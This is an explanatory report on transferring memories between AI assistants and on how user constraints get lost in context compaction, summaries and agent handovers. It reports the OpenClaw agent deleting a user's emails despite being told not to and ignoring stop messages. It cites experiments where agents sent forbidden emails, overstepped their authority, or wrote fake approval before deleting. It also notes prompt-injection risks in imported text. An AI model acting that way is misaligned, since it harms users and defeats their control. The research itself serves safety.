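A company that moves its own memory store can compare the old records with the new ones, but a user who leaves for a competitor can't, because she has no direct access to either company's store. Her main option is to prompt the old assistant to write out what it has stored about her, then paste the answer into the new one.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer

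Anthropic's import tool dates from about March 1, 2026, when the programmer Willison (2026) quoted its text and observed that the feature "is a prompt". If Ruth moved from ChatGPT to Claude, she would follow these steps from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*:

1. In Claude's settings, she selects "Start import" and copies the prompt.
2. She pastes it into ChatGPT. It requests every stored memory and anything else ChatGPT has learned from past conversations, including instructions of the "always" and "never" kind, personal details, projects, tools and corrections. It asks for her own words where possible, forbids summarising, and ends by asking whether the list is complete.
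3. She pastes ChatGPT's answer into Claude and selects "Add to memory". Claude extracts the information it treats as important and saves it as separate entries.
4. She reads the entries and corrects them.

A model writes the list in step 2 rather than copying it from a database. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests switching ChatGPT to its Thinking mode for a more thorough result, which would make no difference if ChatGPT were only copying stored text. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that they may not always work.

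Google followed on March 26 with a similar prompt for Gemini. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, describes the old assistant's answer as a summary of the user's preferences, while Anthropic's prompt asks for the entries themselves. Gemini can also import whole conversations. The user downloads her history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the ZIP file, which can be up to 5 GB (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Only the text of the chats is imported, not images or generated files (Google, *Transfer your history to Gemini*). Google was still promoting both kinds of import in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

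Moving to ChatGPT takes more manual work. *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese business magazine guide that draws on both companies' documentation, has the user export her Claude chats and ask Claude to condense them into a memory file. She then uploads the file to ChatGPT and asks it to save one fact per memory. ChatGPT's desktop app can import skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks.

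Ruth needs both ChatGPT's data export, for her conversations, and the prompt, for her saved notes, because the export appears to leave out the notes. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export is a ZIP file that contains chat history and "other relevant account data" and can take seven days to arrive. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports finding no memory entries in ChatGPT's current export and no separate memory field in Claude's. Ruth should copy her custom instructions straight from the settings page.

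The table shows what these routes carry. "Not included" means that the instructions for the route have no step for it.

| What the user has | Into Claude | Into Gemini | Into ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences and instructions | If the old assistant lists them | If the old assistant lists them, or the user pastes them | If the user puts them in the memory file or pastes them |
| Personal details | As above, but Claude may drop those unrelated to work | If the old assistant lists them | If the user puts them in the memory file |
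| Inferred habits | Only those the old assistant puts into words | Only those the old assistant puts into words | Only those the memory file puts into words |
| Full chat history | Not included | Text only | Not as separate chats |
| Projects | A description, without files | A description, without files | A description, without files |
| Custom assistants | Not included, but the user can upload skills | Not included | Not included, but the desktop app imports skills |
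| Parental controls | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Some of these limits apply even within one company. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user who uploads her export to a second ChatGPT account gets a reference file for one conversation. Her custom instructions, memories, settings and GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT) do not transfer.

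OpenAI lets a parent manage memory on a linked teenager's account, but a family that switches to another company's assistant has to set up whatever controls that company provides. Google's import tool is not available to users under 18 or to supervised accounts, so it cannot move a child's memories to Gemini and leave behind the restrictions that applied to them.

### How the nut allergy and the email rule can change on the way

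The old assistant's records may already differ from what Ruth said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows a user writing "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saving "User prefers work-life balance". That change is harmless, but similar rewording could turn "Do not send any email until I approve it" into "User prefers to review emails". Ruth probably did not choose the wording, since *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that over 95% of the ChatGPT memories it audited came from chats in which the user had not explicitly asked for anything to be saved. Asking ChatGPT for her exact words can recover them only if it finds the original message.

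When the old assistant lists its memories, it can leave out entries, merge them or add something plausible that no record supports. The new assistant then rewrites the list. Goyal and Ray traced most of the loss in free-form notes to the writing step, and an import adds two more writing steps. Asking the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete gives little protection, because the same model that missed an entry is checking the list.

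Claude may not keep the nut allergy, because Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work and warns that it may not retain imported personal details unrelated to work. Before importing, Ruth should turn on the storage of health topics, which is off by default. Afterwards, she should check for the allergy among the new entries. If it is missing, she can add it in a chat or in the memory settings, worded as a constraint: "Never suggest or order food containing nuts for me."

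The greater danger for the email rule is that it arrives as background information. "User prefers to review emails" describes Ruth fairly, but it doesn't forbid anything. Where the new assistant stores the rule may also matter, because an assistant may use memories only when they seem relevant. Google tells users to paste their old custom instructions into Gemini's memory settings, where Ruth's rule would be stored with facts about her. She should type the rule into the new assistant's standing instructions from her own list, not from the export. She also has to reconnect her email account, and can withhold permission to send if the product allows it.

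Anthropic's prompt has no obvious place for Friday's draft, because it covers projects and goals but not promises. The prompt 蘇 recommends is better here because it requests the latest state of each current project, with a date, and a separate list of contradictory or outdated items. It also tells the old assistant not to record its own suggestions as the user's decisions, which guards against one kind of invented entry.

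### How complete is an assistant's account of its own memory?

No published study appears to have measured how accurately Anthropic's or Google's prompt reproduces what an assistant has stored. Goyal and Ray observe that production systems already support memory import and export, but that measurement is missing.

The closest evidence comes from *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two users with unusual personal details, so that an assistant repeating a detail must have taken it from memory and not from general knowledge. After the invented users disclosed these details in conversation, the researchers questioned the assistants and compared what they revealed with the memory that users can see. On average, the visible memory contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants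 revealed.

This suggests that a user who copies only the list in her settings will miss part of what the old assistant has been using. It doesn't show how much of the missing part an export prompt would recover. Jarin and colleagues also found that the wording of a question affected which kinds of detail the assistant revealed, and that adversarial prompts could extract health details that direct questions missed. The study used only two invented users, and a language model did the scoring.

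Ruth can roughly check her export by comparing it with the list she wrote before the move. She should run the prompt again in a new chat, since an entry that appears in only one run may have been omitted from the other or made up. For each missing item, she can ask a specific question, such as "What have I told you about sending email?", and search her downloaded chats for the original, though this finds only the losses she thinks to look for.

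### What the law requires

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and to pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them. They can also ask the old company to send the data directly to the new one, where technically feasible. Using this right must not harm other people's rights, which matters because Ruth's chats contain information about her colleagues.

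The article covers only data that a person "provided". The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this includes data the service observed about her, but not data it inferred or generated. Ruth's message forbidding unapproved email is therefore covered, but the assistant's note that she seems to like short answers, inferred from a year of her reactions, probably isn't. She can still request a copy of such notes under Article 15, the right of access, but that article doesn't give her the right to have them transferred.

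People in the UK have a similar right. *Your right to data portability*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells people that they can make a request verbally but should follow it up in writing. The ICO's guidance for companies, *Right to data portability*, allows them to meet a request with an automated tool that people use to extract their own data. An export button can do this, but an incomplete list from a chatbot would be a poor substitute.

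Article 20 of the GDPR puts duties on the company that holds the data but does not oblige a competitor to import it. A user in Paris can demand her conversations from OpenAI, but she cannot use Google's import tool, which is unavailable in the European Economic Area. Google's help page also excludes the UK, although Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the tool there. Direct transfers between AI companies remain rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes data transfers. The Initiative doubts that companies can still plausibly claim such transfers are technically infeasible.

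The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further. Article 6(9) requires a "gatekeeper", a very large platform company designated by the European Commission, to give users free and continuous access to data that they provided or that their activity generated. This duty covers only the services named in the designation. Virtual assistants are among the services the Commission can designate, but in March 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative reported that the Open Markets Institute and others were still urging the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots. The Initiative also points to Utah's Digital Choice Act, which imposes portability duties on social media services, and says similar bills in other states could eventually cover AI.

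### A common format, and reasons for caution

A shared format would let the new assistant read the old one's records without relying on a model's description of them. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* proposes that users be able to download or directly transfer the data an AI service uses to customise its behaviour for them, though not the model's weights. The Initiative has also written a specification for conversation exports that covers messages, context and metadata.

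Not everyone at the Initiative thinks the format is the main obstacle. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that an AI importer may be able to take data in any format and work out what it means. In an August post, the Initiative (2026) called trust a bigger barrier than data formats. Relying on the importer's interpretation is convincing for music playlists, where a wrongly translated title is easy to spot, but less convincing for Ruth's email rule, because the importer could mistake a prohibition for a preference. A format with separate fields for the type of entry, her exact words, the date and the source would leave less to interpretation. A conversation format alone preserves the message containing the rule but doesn't mark the rule as still applying.

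Easier transfers also carry more risk. Everything Ruth imports falls under the new company's terms, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) warns that a readable archive on a phone could endanger someone at a checkpoint in a conflict zone. 蘇 notes that the file from Claude's export email contains links that give access to the user's data, and advises against pasting them into any chatbot.

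One remedy is to transfer less data. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, has built Selective Memory, a free tool that reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer. It uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, and the user decides what to keep or redact. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that users must install Python and review conversations one at a time, and that the tool's categories may miss information that is dangerous in a particular place. Ruth would have to make sure she didn't remove the nut allergy along with other health details.

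Deleting the data later may not fully undo a transfer. All five assistants in the audit by Jarin and colleagues still revealed some details after deletion. In a separate trial, the researchers had Gemini send email, and information from its memory leaked to outside recipients at a rate of 31.9%. If Ruth had to approve every message, she would have a chance to catch such a leak, which is another reason to set that rule before importing the rest.

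Unwanted instructions can also get in through the import box. Jarin and colleagues found that Copilot stored 25% more personal details, and Claude 15% more, when pasted text contained cues such as "remember". They tested ordinary chats, not import tools, but an import asks the assistant to save what the user pastes. If an AI agent makes the transfer instead, text hidden in the data could redirect it. The Data Transfer Initiative raises this risk for agents that copy personal data between services. Ruth should read the exported list line by line before she pastes it, and remove anything she did not say and does not want the new assistant to follow.

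## Constraints and unfinished tasks lost in summaries and handovers

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Two messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

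Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes this explanation and her remark that she might have missed a leftover instruction to be proactive. Tom's Hardware says the agent started to wipe the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt to delete emails.

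In Yue's account, the agent's context changed while the model stayed the same. A user can therefore lose a constraint even without an upgrade. A successor that takes over mid-task may also have only a summary like this one to work from.

### An experiment with 460 emails

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and a tool that deleted messages without further checks. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

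| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated once | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions came from 20 separate runs, each continued with five different phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing. In the other 47, the agent deleted nothing, so a user would have had no sign that the rule was missing.

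### How many rules survive a summary

To measure the loss more systematically, the researchers wrote 15 rules, including "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted them one at a time into long histories of chats, work with software tools, and online research. A judge model checked whether each rule was still in the summary. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries the researchers compared.

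On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the rate depended heavily on the model, its summarising prompt and the kind of history:

| How the history was shortened | Chat | Work with tools | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
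| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini was the only commercial model in the test, and the histories it summarised were about twice as long as those the other models summarised. Without it, the average would be about 6%. When its prompt had a section for constraints, it kept nearly every rule in research sessions but lost nearly every rule in chats, so a good score in one setting doesn't guarantee a good score in another. The chats had hundreds of turns and moved between topics, much like Ruth's conversations with her assistant.

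Rules that people had written for their own purposes survived slightly more often than most of the inserted ones. Wang and colleagues found 126 such rules in requests to software projects and summarised the records of agents that had worked on them. The agents had sometimes repeated a rule while working, which gave the summariser another chance to include it. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules, but a model asked to choose between a permitted and a forbidden action still chose correctly 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers added the rule back.

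Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive by changing how they word it. With the prompt that has a constraints section, gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of plainly worded rules in tool-use histories. It kept 38% when the user introduced the rule as an important constraint, 36% when the user said it applied for the rest of the session, and 37% when the user did both. Repeating a rule also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions, and repetitions beyond 30 added almost nothing.

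A rule's position in the conversation mattered more. With the same model and prompt, 36% of rules survived from the user's first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. The researchers attribute this to distance, because the request to summarise comes right after the last message. Users tend to state standing rules at the start, where they are least likely to survive. More rules also survive when the history is shorter. At 10,000 tokens, the best summarisers kept about 90% of the rules in tool-use histories. Compacting early isn't an obvious solution, though, because a long job would then need many more summaries.

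Another test closely resembled Ruth's situation. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b email and other tools and let it respond freely to requests covered by six of the rules. In one case, a user had forbidden the assistant to send email. After compaction, he asked it to tell Sarah that he would be late, and it sent the message. Across the six rules, the model complied in 32% of cases after compaction, barely more than the 28% with no rule. It complied in 73% with the full history, and in nearly 100% when the rule was added after the summary. A rule given far back in a long conversation is therefore weaker than a fresh one even before the conversation is summarised.

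### Why the task survives and the rule doesn't

A company that wants an agent to continue after compaction asks the model for a summary of the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that the model therefore keeps whatever it needs to continue. The summary may leave out the rules, because the model can continue without them, though perhaps not correctly.

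The test used programming tasks that took hours and many compactions. The first message contained three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no solution that merely wraps the original. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary started from the previous one, so later summaries could not recover a missing rule. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

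The agents' scores barely reflected the loss of the rules. More frequent compaction made no clear difference to how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the work, because they could reread their own files to check their progress, but none of those files contained the rules. The study can't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating the researchers observed began before the first compaction.

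Summaries of real work lose fewer constraints, but they show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions with a coding agent and found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second judge model. This is far above the 17% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because the count includes descriptions of the product itself. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the requests for features, which resemble a task such as "Write a grant report". They lost instructions about how to work (35.9%) and about what to leave alone (36.8%) about six times as often, and a rule such as "Don't send email without my approval" belongs with these.

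Cutting a history instead of summarizing it does not protect a rule that is in the part removed. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the rules that Wang and colleagues had inserted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cutting is safer than rewriting, citing a study in which agents solved as many programming tasks when software replaced old tool outputs with placeholders as when a model wrote summaries. But Salle and colleagues note that both methods in that study left the original request in place, so neither could lose the rules in it.

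*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolated the cause by comparing three versions of the same context. Agents never overstepped their authority when they had the full history or a shortened version that kept the limits on what they could do. When the shortened version omitted those limits, they overstepped their authority 87% of the time. Long-term notes can lose limits in the same way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use.

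### House rules and trained-in norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models break a rule after compaction. Each scenario states one rule, adds routine work, and then requests something the rule forbids. The model answers with a single tool call, such as an email or a purchase, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule.

None of the seven models broke a rule while it was in the context. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. A judge model checked whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted histories, some from deliberately harder conditions. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it was still present, and in 38% of the cases where it was missing.

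The loss fell almost entirely on rules specific to one organisation. Five of the nine rules were of this kind, such as no email to outsiders, messages only in English, and no purchases over $100. The other four matched norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules and by 6 for the trained-in norms. A model will usually protect a social security number even if nobody has told it to. Nothing in its training forbids an email to an outside lawyer, so Ruth's email rule is like the organisation's rules.

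Chen set a tight limit on the summary's length to force some loss, so the 30% is not an estimate for everyday products. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But some ordinary software did worse than the main test. With the summarising component of LangMem, a toolkit for building agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%, although GLM-5.1 had never broken it after compaction in the main test.

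### The model that summarises and the model that acts

When one model replaces another mid-task, one of them may write the summary and the other act on it. Chen tested every combination of three models on the five organisational rules, with 15 runs per combination. The figures are the share of runs that broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
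| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

When a user moves from Claude to GLM during a task, GLM breaks the rule in 53% of runs if Claude writes the summary, but in 7% if GLM reads the original history and writes its own. GLM looked like the most obedient model in the main test, but much of that was due to its summaries. With a summary from DeepSeek, GLM broke the rule about as often as Claude did with its own summary.

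Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser, and the table supports this: the average violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. The table gives less support to Chen's other conclusion, that violations don't depend on the model that acts. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% (5 of 15 runs) when Claude acted to 93% (14 of 15) when DeepSeek did. Some models are apparently more cautious even when nobody has given them the rule.

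This means that in a migration, the best successor may not write the best handover, so a company should test the two models together in the roles they will have. The experiments that gave a new model an unchanged conversation don't show how well a pair manages a handover, because they involved no summary.

### How "must" weakens

Agents also pass work to one another in plans, notes and reports. A restriction can be passed on this way and still no longer be followed. Suppose Ruth's old assistant writes to its successor: "The report is due Friday. Ruth hasn't approved the email to the funder yet, but that's a formality." The successor knows the approval is missing, but doesn't wait for it before sending the email because the note calls it a formality.

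*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such handovers in invented office tasks. A first agent correctly identified a step required before an action, such as a security review before sharing a file. A model then wrote a handover in one of several styles, and another agent acted on it without seeing the original policy.

| What the handover did | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action taken |
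|---|---|---|
| Passed on the restriction unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Put an existing plan ahead of the restriction | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised through several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

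The researchers chose these styles, so the table shows how much damage each one does, not how often agents write that way. They also told the acting agent to treat the handover as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone, which probably raised the figures in the last column.

An agent can receive a weakened restriction and still avoid the forbidden action, so handovers that weaken more restrictions don't always lead to more forbidden actions. Summarising through several stages weakened almost every restriction, but led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent.

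Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 damaged handovers by describing each restriction in four parts: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can allow it, and what to do in the meantime. Adding all four reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The rate was 7.0% when only the explicit order to stop was left out, and zero when any one of the other parts was left out. For Ruth's email rule, the four parts would be "Do not send", "until Ruth has approved this message", "only Ruth can approve it" and "save it as a draft and ask her".

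Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs. But 95.3% of the restrictions in the handovers were still too weak. If the acting agent passed the same note to a third agent without this instruction, the danger would return.

### Summaries of summaries

A handover changes the agent and also shortens the record, and in a long job both happen repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these effects using 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent scores from 0 to 5 in each round, and eight rounds make a sequence. Liu compared four arrangements:

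- *M*: one agent plays all eight rounds and remembers everything.
- *F*: a new agent plays each round and receives the full record of earlier ones.
- *C*: a new agent plays each round and receives a note of at most 300 characters, whose writer could read the full record.
- *R*: the same, except that the writer saw only the previous note and one round of play.

The loss from handing over is *M* − *R*, using the average scores for the last four rounds. It splits into three parts:

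*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first part is the cost of changing the agent, the second the cost of compressing once, and the third the cost of compressing repeatedly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24, 4.29, 3.47 and 1.65 in the four arrangements. The table gives the parts for three models, each on the ten games where it lost most:

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Share of loss due to repetition |
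|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing the agent barely hurt performance, and with Astra the new agents did slightly better than the one that had played throughout. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. The games' designer could state all the rules within the notes' 300-character limit, so space wasn't the main obstacle. Giving the writer the full record recovered most of the loss, while asking it to revise the old note or keep a structured list of findings recovered little.

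These agents had to discover the rules, whereas Ruth stated hers. "Don't send email without my approval" is hard to misunderstand, so the loss may be smaller, but it would still build up. When one of Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. If the same rate applied independently at every step, only 44% of the facts would remain after seven more notes, apart from any that a later writer restored. Salle and colleagues saw a similar decline in rules that agents had received in plain words. A company should therefore keep the original conversation and write every new summary from it.

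### Handing over the Friday draft

For an unfinished task, a handover needs to record what has been decided, what has been done and what remains, as well as any prohibitions. Suppose Ruth has confirmed that the draft report due on Friday should cover two years, and the assistant, with her approval, has emailed her colleague Tom for the staff costs. Then another model takes over. If it starts the task again, it may email Tom a second time or reopen the question of how many years to cover. If it reads only that the assistant contacted Tom, it may conclude that the work is finished.

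Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, designed a handover for this situation. Their own example is an invoice that the user has chosen and the first model has paid, but whose receipt it has not yet sent. The method has three steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the software lists the choices the user has confirmed, the actions that records show are complete, and the obligations still open. It then freezes the list, so the successor can't drop an obligation by forgetting it.
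2. The successor writes a plan for all the remaining work, on a copy of the environment where possible.
3. The software rejects the plan if it repeats a completed action or leaves an obligation uncovered. Otherwise it carries out the plan and marks an obligation as met only when there is a record that the action succeeded.

For Ruth, the list might look like this:

| Item | Status | Evidence | What the successor should do |
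|---|---|---|---|
| The report covers two years | Confirmed | Ruth's message on Tuesday | Keep to it |
| Email to Tom about staff costs | Done | Sent folder | Use his reply and don't write again |
| Draft report for Ruth | Open, due Friday | Assistant's promise on Monday | Finish it and show it to her |
| No email without Ruth's approval | In force until she revokes it | Ruth's own words | Save a draft and ask her |

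Deng and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks in which GPT-5.4-mini began each task and GPT-5.5 could take over. With a plain takeover, the pair completed 58.9% of the tasks. Adding the frozen list raised this to 62.1%. Having the successor also plan all the remaining work raised it to 65.4%, and checking that plan before carrying it out raised it to 70.8%. GPT-5.5 working alone completed 69.6%, at about three times the cost. The list alone accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement, and most of the rest came from checking the successor's plan against the list.

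In an audit, the lists contained all 50 choices that users had confirmed, but only 62 of 68 open obligations. The six missing obligations were changes implied in the request but not stated. Later checks caught four, but in the other two cases the system reported an unfinished task as complete.

The Friday promise could easily be a seventh. The method identifies unfinished tasks from the user's request and the tools' records, and the researchers note that those records omit things disclosed only in conversation. If the assistant volunteered "I'll have a draft for you by Friday", that promise may have left no calendar entry or task. Sun and colleagues did not test commitments either. Until someone tests them, Ruth should turn such promises into dated tasks.

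### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for better summaries. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the general prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses. In chats, this raised the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Most rules were still lost, so the other remedies keep rules away from the summariser or restore them afterwards.

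| Remedy | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate register of constraints (Wang and colleagues) | Kept 90% to 95% of rules; compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% | Misses some rules, and promises by design |
| Pinning the rule after each summary (Chen) | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | Someone must first identify the rule |
| Placing the rule in the system message (Chen) | Compaction added no violations | Users often can't write there |
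| Restating the rule once (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with deletions fell from 30% to 13% | The user has to notice the compaction |

A **register** is a list of the user's lasting rules, maintained by a second, small model. The model reads each message from the user and adds any new lasting rule to the list, which the software then attaches to every summary. The process takes at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens. The register was weakest on rules about actions, the kind Ruth most needs it to catch, and missed 17% of those in chats. The model also ignores the assistant's messages, so it wouldn't record the promise of a draft, and it skips background facts that don't imply a rule, so it might miss "I'm allergic to nuts". The published procedure has no step for removing a rule that the user has revoked.

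**Pinning** means that the software copies the rule back into the context, word for word, after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens per rule. In Chen's larger run there were no violations, which puts the true rate below 1.4% for scenarios like these. Pinning didn't make the models too cautious. They completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only somewhere in the history. Pinning also worked when 15 irrelevant rules stood beside the relevant one. However, each scenario had one clearly stated rule, and pinning can't protect a constraint that nobody has put into words. A recent message that falsely claimed the authority to cancel the rule led to violations in 17% of runs, and labelling the rule as not open to cancellation only reduced this to 10%.

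**The system message** is a block of instructions that the company or programmer running the assistant places before the conversation. Some software leaves it unchanged during compaction. In Chen's comparison, compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, but added 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. A company could put its users' constraints in the system message, but Ruth can do so only if her assistant's custom instructions go there. She can find out by testing her email rule after a long conversation.

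**Restating the rule** is the only one of the four that needs no help from the company, but it was also the least effective. In one of the 13 sessions where it failed, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

The gap between 13% for restating and 0% for pinning probably exaggerates how much they differ. Both put the rule back after a summary, but Chen's scenarios end with a single decision, while the agent in the inbox could keep working for hundreds of turns with a user who kept telling it to continue. Nobody has tested pinning in a session like that. Software that holds every email for Ruth's approval is still safer, because it doesn't depend on what is in the model's context.

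Any of these remedies can pass a short test but fail in use, as Yue's instruction did after working on a small inbox. To test whether a successor follows Ruth's email rule, the tester should let the conversation grow until the software has compacted it several times before asking for an email. One compaction isn't enough, because violations in Chen's tests rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

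## Moving preferences that are stored in model weights

Text about a user can be given to a new model unchanged, even if the model fails to follow it. A personal adapter, the set of extra weights trained on one person's choices, is harder to move. Suppose an adapter on Ruth's phone has learned from hundreds of examples how she labels her notes. She never wrote this habit down, and nobody can read it from the adapter's weights, so when the manufacturer ships a new base model, she has no text describing the habit to give it.

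The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Heirloom, a system for phones that Chen and colleagues described in November 2026. They tested each of several ways of handling an old adapter on the same people and the same upgrades.

### Why an old adapter stops fitting

An adapter adds a correction, *BA*, to a table of weights. The correction must have the same shape as the table, and training has fitted it to the numbers that normally reach that point in the network.

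When a phone moves from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the adapter's shapes no longer match the model's. The new model has 24 layers instead of 28, and 18 of them use a different kind of attention (the part of a layer that relates each word to the others), so many of the tables that the adapter corrected no longer exist. The vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can read and write, grows from about 152,000 entries to 248,000, and its entries are numbered differently. Phi-4-mini has the same number of layers as Phi-3.5-mini, but its vocabulary is six times as large, and only some of the old tables have a counterpart of the same shape.

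An adapter can also stop working even when its shapes match the new model's. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is an updated version of Qwen3-4B, with the same layers and vocabulary but different weights after further training. The old adapter loads without an error, but a layer that used to receive *x* now receives a somewhat different *x′*, so the adapter adds *BAx′*, a correction it wasn't trained to make.

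Chen and colleagues measured the damage with LaMP, a public benchmark built from people's past choices. In its film-tagging task, a model predicts which of 15 tags a user gave a film from the film's description. They used data from 19 users, each with 92 to 251 films. For each user, they trained a personal adapter on three quarters of the films and tested it on the rest, and did this four times so that every film was tested once. Before any upgrade, the personal models predicted the user's tag correctly 54% to 59% of the time, depending on the base model.

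### Starting again or copying the adapter

The simplest response is to discard the old adapter. The vendor supplies a general adapter for the new base model, trained on other people's films, and the phone starts learning about its user from scratch. With the general adapter alone, accuracy fell by 12.1 to 15.4 points across three upgrades. In the move to Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of the 19 users got worse results than before.

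An adapter can be copied to a new base model only when their shapes match. After the Qwen3-4B refresh, the copied adapter was 7.2 points less accurate than it had been on the old base, and it got 23% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Using the vendor's adapter would have lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, so copying kept about half of the accuracy that personalisation had added.

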